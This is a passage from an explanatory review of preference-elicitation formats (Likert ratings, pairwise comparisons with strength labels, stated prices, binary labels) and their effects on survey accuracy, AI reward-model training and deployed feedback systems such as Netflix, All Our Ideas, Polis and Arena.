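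People also needed a 90-second video to learn how quadratic voting worked, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% in the Likert groups. Apart from the video, it took about as long as Likert ratings with the importance question. Asking how much an issue matters may therefore be a reasonable substitute when researchers need to keep dropout low or can't teach participants a new system.

In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave Brisbane city councillors summaries of residents' opinions, collected through either Likert ratings or quadratic votes, and compared these opinions with how the councillors voted. The slopes relating opinions to votes were almost identical, at 0.71 for Likert ratings and 0.74 for quadratic votes. This small pilot tested how closely politicians' votes matched residents' opinions, so it is not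 a failed replication of the donation experiments. Councillors may also follow their party regardless of the survey results.

### Attention, realism and analysis

Switching from Likert ratings to quadratic voting changes the number of possible answers, makes people trade issues off against one another, and uses up more of a fixed budget for stronger opinions. Any of these changes could make people think harder. To find out which one matters, a study could show all the issues together on sliders, with and without a budget, and test how well each version predicts the same later choices. None of the experiments in this section included a slider, so they can't confirm that sliders predict individuals' judgements better than other formats.

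Making a survey resemble the real decision doesn't guarantee accuracy. Of the Swiss formats, the one that described a single applicant in a paragraph was most like the official leaflets, but its predictions correlated least with the votes in the main sample. Voters have a reason to read carefully that survey respondents lack, and a less realistic format may partly make up for the difference.

The order of the questions can change which format looks best. Huber and colleagues found that full-profile questions predicted choices significantly better when they came after the other tasks than when they came first. People may need practice before they know what they want, or at least before they can express it consistently. Practice may also have helped the comparisons in PPAINT, which came after the ratings.

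## Training and evaluating AI models on ratings, comparisons and preference strength

AI developers usually ask people which of two responses is better, but the answers don't show how much better it is. Quadratic voting was designed to address the same problem. Some developers have added strength labels, ratings or prices to their comparisons, and several studies have tested whether this extra information produces better models.

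### From comparisons to strength labels

Comparisons became the standard format because people found them natural to answer and researchers needed relatively few of them. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for that reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people two short segments of the program's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained several models to predict these choices and asked people about the segments on which the models disagreed most. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, this approach can work with human feedback on as little as 1% of the program's actions.

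Chatbot developers adopted the method and later added labels for preference strength. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, annotators say whether one response is slightly better, better or much better than the other. They can reject both as invalid, but they can't rate them as equal, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

Large developers rarely publish the exact questions they ask annotators, so NVIDIA's datasets are some of the best evidence of recent practice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the same six labels for 40,476 pairs of responses, using more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Other open datasets contain numerical answers, such as the prices people say they would pay for a better response in CardinalPrefs (2025) and harmfulness ratings from 0 to 100 in PluriHarms (2026).

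People differ in how they use strength labels, as they do with other scales. NVIDIA's annotators for general questions, science and coding came from Scale AI, and their answers clustered around "better". The annotators for languages other than English came from a company called Translated and more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses more alike.

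The published labels are also more consistent than the raw answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people judged each pair, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.489). The researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart, and then excluded the 22% of the remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero. This raised kappa to 0.878, as removing disagreements is bound to do. The cleaned data may be better for learning what a group prefers, but they leave out many of the pairs on which people's tastes differ, which are especially useful for predicting an individual's judgements.

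### Ratings and comparisons that seemed to disagree

In an early test on chatbot responses, ratings and comparisons appeared to disagree most of the time. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model that is very weak by today's standards. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. They then checked whether the workers comparing each pair chose the response with the higher rating.

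| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first is better | Comparison: second is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first is higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second is higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, the sum of the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is a difference in detail more than a contradiction. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%.

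The formats conflict less than the headline figure suggests, but the answers were still very noisy. Both formats produced a winner in only 41.5% of pairs, and they disagreed on about a third of those, compared with the half expected from random answers.

Much of that noise probably came from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one worker's comparisons matched the combined comparisons of three others, and found 62.7% agreement, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table have 63.1% agreement. Changing both the format and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing only the people. The format may still have had some effect, because the ratings and comparisons came from two panels of three, which should agree more closely than a single worker and a panel.

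In an additional check, annotators rated two responses side by side. The results also differed from those of the original one-at-a-time ratings for 58% of pairs, almost as often as ratings and comparisons disagreed. The researchers think that people pay attention to different qualities when they see both responses. In one of their examples, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people rating them separately marked the dense response down for not following the instructions.

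### Why each system looked better in its own format

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format changes the resulting AI system. They had too few human answers for training, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons, and trained one reward model on each set. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People judged the selected responses against those from an older OpenAI model, using either ratings or comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

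| How people judged the responses | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each system came out ahead when people judged it in the format of its training data. This may be because each format draws attention to different qualities. If people favour dense responses when comparing but not when rating, a reward model trained on comparisons will pick dense responses, which will do well in a test that also uses comparisons.

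However, the ratings-trained system leads by only 0.7 points. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the two systems effectively tied in the test with ratings. The question is therefore why the other system's 5.9-point lead disappeared when people used ratings.

Ties explain a little of the difference between formats. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so more ties make the gap between systems look smaller. But if ties were as common here as in the 500 human pairs, they would only reduce a 5.9-point lead to about 5.1 points. Noise in the ratings could account for much of the rest, since a lenient person may have rated one response and a strict person the other. The experiment therefore gives good reason to test a system in more than one format, but only weak evidence that people actually prefer different systems when they rate responses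 than when they compare them.

### NVIDIA's test on the same responses

A fairer test of the formats collects both kinds of answer from the same people. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators saw two responses, rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose one and labelled how strongly they preferred it. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with preference strength, partly because the annotators could see both responses and keep their answers consistent. The comparisons still added some detail, favouring one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

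The researchers trained reward models on each kind of answer, starting from the same language model. For ratings, the loss is the squared difference between the model's score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ and the human rating $s$:

$$L_{\text{ratings}}=\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2$$

For comparisons, let $d$ be the model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The researchers tried three losses:

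$$L_{\text{regular}}=-\log\sigma(d),\qquad L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(d-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(d)$$

Here $\sigma(z)$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The regular loss does not use preference strength. The margin loss stays high until the chosen response is ahead by more than $m$, and the scaled loss counts a strong preference two or three times. If annotators called a response much better than the other and the model scores it only 1 point higher, the regular loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

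The next table shows scores on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training data | Loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | Squared difference | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | Squared difference | 92.4 |
| Comparisons | Regular | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Scaled | 92.7 |
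| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Regular | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Scaled | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons score within 0.3 points of each other on RewardBench, well inside the margin of error of about one point for each score. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the answers. RewardBench consists of comparisons, which should have favoured the models trained on comparisons, so the draw is slightly better for ratings than it seems.

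The evidence for combining the formats is weaker. The combined method trains a model on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons. It scored 0.7 points higher than ratings alone with the scaled loss, but no higher with the other two losses. Like the combined survey tasks that Huber and colleagues tested, the combined model also used more answers, so its advantage may not come from mixing formats.

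The researchers raised the model's RewardBench score to 94.1, then the highest on the public leaderboard, by changing its parameters further in the direction they had moved during the second stage of training. They tried 29 sizes for this extra change. If they chose the best one by its RewardBench score, 94.1 slightly overstates the model's performance.

Later results make the ranking of these methods even less certain. Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench because the best models were scoring above 95% and because the formatting of some tasks revealed the answer. On RM-Bench, a harder test, the model that scored 94.1% on RewardBench scored 70.7%. A newer model, which they trained with the scaled loss on only the comparisons from the same dataset, scored 77.3%. The newer model started from a better version of Llama, so the comparison isn't clean, but a lead on RewardBench didn't guarantee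 a lead on other tests. Among models trained on the larger 2025 dataset, the best that used the scaled loss reached 82.4%, and one that writes a critique of a response before scoring it reached 84.2%.

Strength labels also made little difference in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by an AI model, chatbots trained with the regular, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, while the original model scored 55.7. Training with the best reward model instead raised the score to 58.6 with one reinforcement learning method and 85.0 with another. The training method therefore mattered far more here than whether the data included strength.

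Ratings have a practical advantage that these scores don't measure. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 usually gives scores in that range, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The model that scored 94.1 gave responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Two prompts that comparisons can't weigh

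A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot has to weigh better responses to some prompts against worse responses to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons of responses don't always contain enough information to make this choice.

Suppose versions A and B respond differently to only two prompts. When asked about a medicine, A gives correct advice and B makes a dangerous mistake. When asked for a poem, B writes a slightly better one than A. A developer who cares most about safety prefers A, while another who runs a poetry website and cares mainly about poems prefers B.

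Both developers prefer A's medical answer and B's poem, so their comparisons are identical. An algorithm given only these comparisons has to recommend the same version to both, which will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind can't help, because the two developers would give the same answers.

The proof covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. If the developers said which of the two improvements mattered more, or which version they preferred overall, those answers would also be comparisons and would tell them apart. The problem is therefore partly that developers compare the wrong things.

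The proof also treats each comparison as certain. Gölz and colleagues assumed that people choose less consistently when they care less, so repeated comparisons would give some information about preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most training datasets contain only one comparison for each pair. They add that consistency can be misleading. Nearly everyone will reject a response that contains an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two errors as equally serious.

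### Asking what a better response is worth

To measure strength across prompts, Whitfill and Slocum asked people for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a rating of 1. If $w$ is the price of moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises

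$$\left(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\right)^2$$

so that the gap between its scores matches the price. One $5 improvement then counts as much as five $1 improvements. The researchers also made a version of DPO that works in this way, called cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO).

Five labellers supplied more than 25,000 prices, and they said pricing took only about 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. They tended to give the highest prices to pairs in which one response had failed seriously. In one pair with a value of 6.34, the worse response was just a spreadsheet error message. A pair with a value of 0.13 had two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one more formal than the other.

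The most direct test used pairs of chatbot versions that differed on three prompts. Labellers priced the better response to each prompt, then said which version they preferred overall. CDPO picked the labeller's preferred version in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The published percentages imply that CDPO was right in 32 of these, DPO was right in 4, and the labeller had no preference in the other 12.

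This tests individual prediction because it uses a person's answers about separate prompts to predict that person's overall choice. The more detailed format did better, as the slider did in the four-format experiment. But the labellers may have added up their own prices before naming the better version, which would exaggerate how well prices predict the choice. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so part of the gap may be luck.

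The advantage was less clear after full training. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the human answers and checked how often it ranked the preferred response higher on held-out pairs.

| Measure | DPO, comparisons only | CDPO, with prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs count in proportion to their price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs count by importance, according to an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
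| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

In the first row, both methods have a test error of about 49%, hardly better than guessing. CDPO did better on the pairs with high prices and worse on matters of style, as expected if it concentrates on important differences. But the results depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. At a lower value, CDPO led 65% to 50% on the first measure, and at a higher value both methods scored 34%.

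CDPO also won 5.9% of its contests on Arena-Hard, compared with 3.8% for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as 55% more wins, but the difference is only about ten wins on a test of 500 prompts and could be chance. In a simulation where another AI model supplied the preferences, CDPO earned 50% more reward than DPO. This shows how useful precise measurements of preference strength could be, though the prices people give are far noisier.

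### How far stated prices can be trusted

Participants in these experiments did not pay the prices they gave, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real prices did not differ greatly. Exaggeration is harmless if people inflate every price by the same factor, because the ranking of the chatbots stays the same. It would matter if people inflated prices for some kinds of improvement more than others, for instance by offering a high price for medical accuracy because it seems the responsible answer.

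The small number of labellers is a more serious limitation. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave all the prices. In a small check their labels matched only about 67% of the time, and each pair in the training data had a price from just one of them. The results show that a few trained people can give useful prices, but the general public might find the task harder.

The theory also concerns a single developer's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum say they aren't trying to combine the preferences of different people. If a developer used prices to find out what a group wants, rich people could have more influence because they can offer more. The researchers divide each labeller's prices by their spread, which removes differences in wealth but, like standardising slider ratings, also removes real differences in how much people care. Prices look promising for predicting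 one person's choices between chatbots, but the study doesn't show that they predict a group's choices.

### Training on yes/no answers and sliders

Developers can also train a chatbot on binary ratings, which companies can collect cheaply through thumbs-up buttons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. In their experiments, it did as well as or better than methods based on comparisons. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on training methods, gives the loss for one response as

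$$L=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\left(\beta(r-z_0)\right)\right] & \text{if it is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\left(\beta(r-z_0)\right) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to give this response than it was before training, $z_0$ is the reference point, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss changes around it. If $r$ is 2 above $z_0$, and $\beta$ and both weights are 1, the loss is 0.12 for a liked response and 0.88 for a disliked one. Training reduces the loss by making liked responses more likely and disliked ones less likely. With equal weights, the push is equally strong in both cases and weakens as $r$ moves away from $z_0$ in either direction.

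The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ help when one kind of label is much more common than the other. With 100 liked responses and 1,000 disliked ones, a developer could give each liked response ten times as much weight as each disliked one. This balances the overall dataset, but it doesn't correct for differences between people's thresholds for liking a response.

KTO's results show that a chatbot can learn well from binary labels, but not that yes/no questions measure preferences well. Developers can create binary labels by splitting existing comparisons into winners and losers. These labels still record the result of a comparison, so they don't depend on how good each person thinks a response must be to earn a "yes". To test the question format, researchers would need to ask similar groups of people for yes/no ratings and comparisons of the same responses, then train a chatbot on each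 set of answers.

PRISM, the slider dataset with participants from 75 countries, is better suited to studying both individuals and groups. Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to an anonymous identifier and a detailed profile, so researchers can predict a person's later ratings from earlier ones. The dataset also includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, which can be used to estimate what a broader population prefers.

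The way PRISM collected its ratings limits some of their uses. According to Kirk and colleagues, participants first rated responses from up to four models, then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, rating two of its responses in each later turn. The later ratings are of similar responses and come only from people who already preferred that model. Averaging all the ratings to rank the models would therefore mix first impressions from everyone with later scores from people who preferred each model. Using only the opening turns avoids this problem.

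### AI judges that score or compare

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and these may not need the same question format as people. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had language models judge three sets of political texts for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign adverts, and grandstanding in Congress. The models either scored each text from 1 to 9 or compared pairs. The researchers checked the results against thousands of human comparisons.

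When a model gave a single score, it mostly used the same few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most adverts a 1 or an 8. This produced many ties, and comparisons matched people's judgements better than these scores did. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible score before it gives one, and a researcher can use these probabilities to calculate a weighted average. If the model gives a 60% probability to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 6, the average is 7.2. These averaged scores matched people's judgements at least as well as comparisons did. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the best models in the study, after it had seen five examples.

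| Texts | Test error, scoring / comparing | Correlation with human ranking, scoring / comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 23% / 23% | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| Negativity of adverts | 19% / 19% | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Grandstanding | 33% / 33% | 0.66 / 0.56 |

Scoring and comparison predicted individual human comparisons equally well, but scoring was better at reproducing the overall ranking. Scoring 1,000 texts also takes only 1,000 judgements, while comparing every pair would take almost 500,000. The score is an average weighted by the model's probabilities for each of the nine points on the scale, so it can take far more than nine values, like a slider. Human raters can't report such probabilities, so this result doesn't suggest that people should stop making comparisons.

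Comparisons were still useful as training data. A much smaller model trained on 2,000 human comparisons did about as well as the large models on the first two sets of texts and better on the third, where its ranking correlated at 0.73 with the human ranking. Licht and colleagues found that training on scores was less efficient and gave less stable results, although they calculated those scores from comparisons instead of asking people for them.

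*HelpSteer2-Preference* also found that reward models did better when they scored responses one at a time. A model trained to read two responses and name the better one reached 90.0 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for the model trained on helpfulness ratings. Having the model write an explanation before choosing lowered its score to 88.1. The researchers suspect that a direct comparison is harder for a model because it has to assess both responses before deciding.

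In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to respond to 150 requests. They trained a small model to predict these ratings from a request and a description of the person. Five larger AI models first compared either two requests for the same person or two people for the same request. An Elo system turned their votes into scores, and the small model learned from the scores, from the order they implied, or from both. As in the four-format experiment, the researchers measured errors separately for individuals and groups.

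| Training | Average error for individuals | Average error for the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | 0.296 |
| Scores only | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Comparisons only | 0.179 | 0.244 |
| Scores, then comparisons | 0.166 | 0.228 |

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on comparisons predicted individuals' judgements better than models trained on scores, by more than chance would easily explain. They were slightly worse at predicting the group's judgements, but that difference is well within the margin of error. This resembles the four-format experiment, where comparisons did reasonably well for individuals and badly for groups.

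The scores and comparisons also came from the same AI votes, so the experiment tests how to train a model, not which question to ask. The scores were at a disadvantage because the researchers rounded them to whole numbers from 0 to 9, while the comparisons kept finer differences. Shi and colleagues also trained a model directly on the human ratings. Its errors were 0.164 for individuals and 0.230 for the group, almost the same as the best model's in the table. For this task, comparisons by several strong AI models were nearly as useful as ratings from the people.

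### What published evaluations leave out

Human judgements are still the usual standard for checking AI judges, but researchers often don't explain how they collected them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long AI-generated texts. No format dominated, as about 26% of the papers used binary judgements, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% Likert ratings and 21% other numerical scales. Some papers used more than one format.

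The reviewers looked for 20 details that another team would need to interpret or repeat an evaluation. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20. The reviewers counted a detail as present if a paper mentioned it at all, so the papers probably left out more than these counts show.

| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
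| Instructions to annotators | About 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as uncertainty | 9% |

Formats are difficult to compare across papers when the papers omit the instructions given to raters and the rules for removing data. A higher agreement figure for comparisons could come from the format, from clearer instructions, or from removing the pairs on which people disagreed, as NVIDIA did.

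Many evaluations are also too small to detect the effects a change of format might have. Among papers that gave the figures, the median evaluation covered 170 texts, and the most common number of annotators was three. With 170 independent judgements, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 5.9-point lead Bansal and colleagues found for training on comparisons. Mei and colleagues found no paper that used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

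## What deployed systems show

Some companies and public bodies collect very large amounts of feedback. Netflix at one point had more than 10 billion star ratings, according to Variety, and Arena's public log for its first sixteen months contains 1.8 million votes. But these organisations seldom publish tests that randomly assign people to formats. They also tend to change other things along with the format, such as who answers, when, and what the answers are for.

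| System | Question format | Whose judgement it predicts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Stars, later thumbs | Individual's | Number of ratings in company tests |
| All Our Ideas | Comparisons | Group's | Two case studies |
| Polis | Agree, disagree or pass | Group's | A constitution for a chatbot |
| Arena | Comparisons with ties | Group's | Millions of public votes |
| ChatGPT | Thumbs, alongside other signals | Users' in general | OpenAI's account of a failed update |

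### Netflix's move from stars to thumbs

In April 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members had misunderstood the stars, which Netflix used to personalise each member's suggestions rather than to calculate a public average, as shopping sites do. In the company's tests, thumbs tripled the number of ratings.

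Netflix had also found that star ratings were a poor guide to what people watched. Todd Yellin, its vice president of product, told journalists that members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often, so Netflix had come to rely more on viewing behaviour than on ratings. Sengupta and colleagues report that company spokespeople also hoped a format that didn't separate "guilty pleasures" from "great films" would match viewing better. Netflix was therefore partly changing what it wanted to predict, from how good a member thinks a film is to whether that member will watch it.

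Netflix's tests included hundreds of thousands of members, so chance can't explain the 200% increase in ratings. But Netflix didn't publish whether or how much the recommendations improved. The increase also can't be attributed to fewer options alone, because thumbs made the purpose of rating clearer too. In Sparling and Sen's experiment, people rated only about 6% more items with thumbs than with stars. Those people had agreed to take part in a study about rating, while Netflix members could ignore the buttons, so the experiment may understate the effect. Still, it's hard to believe that fewer options alone tripled the number of ratings.

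More ratings can make up for less detail in each one. Kluver and colleagues' film data suggest that a thumbs rating carries roughly half as much information as a star rating. If so, and if Netflix gets three times as many ratings, the total information rises by about half. The gain isn't evenly shared among members, though. If the extra ratings all come from members who had never rated anything, Netflix learns something about their tastes for the first time, but it learns half as much as before from each rating by a member who had always used the stars.

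Sengupta and colleagues think comparisons would serve Netflix customers better than thumbs, because comparisons predicted individuals' choices better in their experiment. Their case is plausible, but they paid people to answer every question, and nobody knows how many viewers would answer comparisons on Netflix. They also compared the formats at equal numbers of questions. If viewers would give three thumbs ratings for every comparison, a fair test would compare the error after 72 yes/no ratings with the error after 24 comparisons, which the paper doesn't discuss. Comparisons also require a viewer to have seen both films. Someone who has watched 50 titles could compare 1,225 pairs, so this isn't a serious obstacle for regular viewers, but it rules out the format for new members.

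In 2022, Netflix added a double thumbs-up for things people love, giving it a three-point scale. Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* says that members can feel more than like or dislike, and that the new button makes recommendations more specific. According to TechSpot's *Super Like*, subscribers had complained that the existing buttons were too binary, and Netflix tested the new one for almost a year. If a perfectly consistent person used all three points equally often, ties would make about 16% of predicted choices between 100 titles wrong, compared with 25% for a yes/no rating. The change fits the four-format experiment's finding that binary ratings are too coarse for individuals, but Netflix gave no figures on whether predictions improved.

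### Comparing ideas that the public wrote

A wiki survey asks one question with many possible answers, and respondents can add their own. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) uses pairwise comparisons. For example, the New York City Mayor's Office used the researchers' website, All Our Ideas, to ask which of two ideas was better for creating "a greener, greater New York City". The survey started in October 2010 with 25 ideas. Over four months, 1,436 respondents gave 31,893 responses and suggested 464 more ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents.

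Comparisons suit such a survey because people can answer as many or as few as they like, and have to set priorities when they might otherwise approve of everything. Comparisons also make cheating harder, since respondents can't choose which pair they see. In an earlier survey, someone got around this by clicking "I can't decide" until a favourite idea came up, then voting for it. The website now discards any vote that directly follows a skip.

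The New York analysis used 26,604 valid votes on 269 ideas, or 0.74 votes for each possible pair. This is as sparse as the four-format experiment, but each idea appeared in about 198 votes, compared with about 74 for each item there. Salganik and Levy filled the gaps with a statistical model. If $\theta_{j,a}$ is how much person $j$ values idea $a$, the model assumes that

$$P(j \text{ picks } a \text{ over } b)=\Phi(\theta_{j,a}-\theta_{j,b}), \qquad \theta_{j,a}\sim N(\mu_a,1)$$

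The second part means that people's opinions of idea $a$ follow a bell curve around its average appeal, $\mu_a$. Someone who values one idea 1 point more than another picks it 84% of the time. But if the two ideas' average appeals differ by 1 point, a randomly chosen person picks the more popular one only 72% of the time, because some people value the less popular one more.

An idea's score is its estimated chance of beating a random idea for a random respondent, multiplied by 100. This is a Borda score, but the model estimates the result for every pair that nobody compared. The website needed something quicker for its live results, so it used

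$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{wins}+1}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+2}$$

This quick score is close to a win rate, except that a new idea starts at 50 and its score moves less with each further vote. The quick score had a correlation of about 0.95 with the full model in the New York survey and in a similar one by the OECD.

Sengupta and colleagues suggest that binary ratings might work better than comparisons in wiki surveys. Their evidence is weak, because their Borda calculation may have penalised items for missing pairs, which neither wiki-survey score does. However, the wiki surveys don't show that comparisons are better either. Salganik and Levy didn't test their scores on held-out votes, and they list consistency and validity as questions for later research. The respondents weren't a random sample of New Yorkers, and a small number of them supplied most of the votes.

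Whichever format a survey uses, an idea's score also depends on its wording. The winning idea in New York was to keep drinking water clean by banning fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, in the city's watershed. Staff at the Mayor's Office said they would have written about protecting the watershed and left fracking out.

The model is much less useful for predicting individuals. It estimates about 375,000 opinions, one for each person and idea, and about 90% of these are on ideas the person never voted on. In those cases, it treats the person's opinion as the average opinion plus random variation. Unlike matrix factorisation, it doesn't use a person's other votes to find people with similar tastes. This limitation comes from the choice of analysis, and the same comparisons could support a more personal model.

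The *Wiki surveys* section of *Bit by Bit*, Salganik's textbook on social research, reports that the wiki survey website has hosted more than 10,000 surveys with over 15 million responses. People will evidently answer comparisons without pay, at least about civic questions. The New York survey averaged 19 valid votes per session.

### Agreeing with one statement at a time

Polis, another tool for collecting opinions from large groups, uses something close to a binary rating. People see one statement at a time, often written by another participant, and choose agree, disagree or pass. The software groups together people who vote alike. It can then look for statements that every group supports, using a measure called group-aware consensus:

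$$C=\prod_g\frac{a_g+1}{n_g+2}$$

Here $a_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agree and $n_g$ is the number who voted. Suppose a group of 800 and a group of 200 vote on two statements. The first statement gets 90% agreement in the large group and 20% in the small one, so 76% of all voters agree. The second gets 70% in both groups. The first has more support overall, but its consensus score is about 0.18, compared with 0.49 for the second.

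In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write a list of principles for a chatbot's behaviour, called a constitution. About 1,000 Americans contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers turned widely supported statements into principles, and Anthropic trained one model on them and another on a constitution its own staff had written. In Anthropic's tests, people found the two models about equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

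The project asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with principles, but in training, an AI model compared two responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Agree/disagree questions are suited to finding rules that most people accept, but they don't settle which rule should take priority when two conflict. For example, nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but disagree about what it should say about a bad poem.

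A wiki survey would have made people choose between honesty and kindness, but it wouldn't have shown whether they accepted the one they didn't choose. An idea can score low because people dislike it or because they like the others more. The project doesn't show which format better predicts what the public wants, because nobody put the same statements to similar people in both formats. The two models' constitutions differed in content, so the lower bias isn't evidence for the agree/disagree format.

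### Arena's votes on chatbots

Arena's visitors can choose one of two responses, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The Bradley–Terry model behind the leaderboard does not allow for ties, so Arena has counted a tie as halfway between a win and a loss, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes.

Arena's "both are bad" button adds an absolute judgement to a comparison. This makes Arena unusually useful for studying question formats, because the same people give both kinds of answer about the same responses on the same screen. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used this feature to test whether people's standards change. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so the models should not have improved or declined.

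For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose by about 14 points in a little over seven months. Over the same months, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner stayed flat, with a margin of error of ±1.9 points. So people seem to have raised their threshold for an acceptable response, while their choices between responses hardly changed.

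The share also rose among voters tracked for at least a month, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise. The recorded features of the prompts, such as language, subject and difficulty, explain little of it. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves and identifies voters by internet address, which several people can share. People may also have learned to ask harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels missed. Still, the results are strong evidence that a "no" from 2024 doesn't mean the same as a "no" from 2023.

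A developer who collects binary ratings over several years could therefore mistake rising standards for a worse product. To test a correction, Chen and colleagues measured each month's change on other models' pairs and subtracted it. This reduced the average model's upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do the same by keeping a few old responses in its surveys and checking how their approval rates change.

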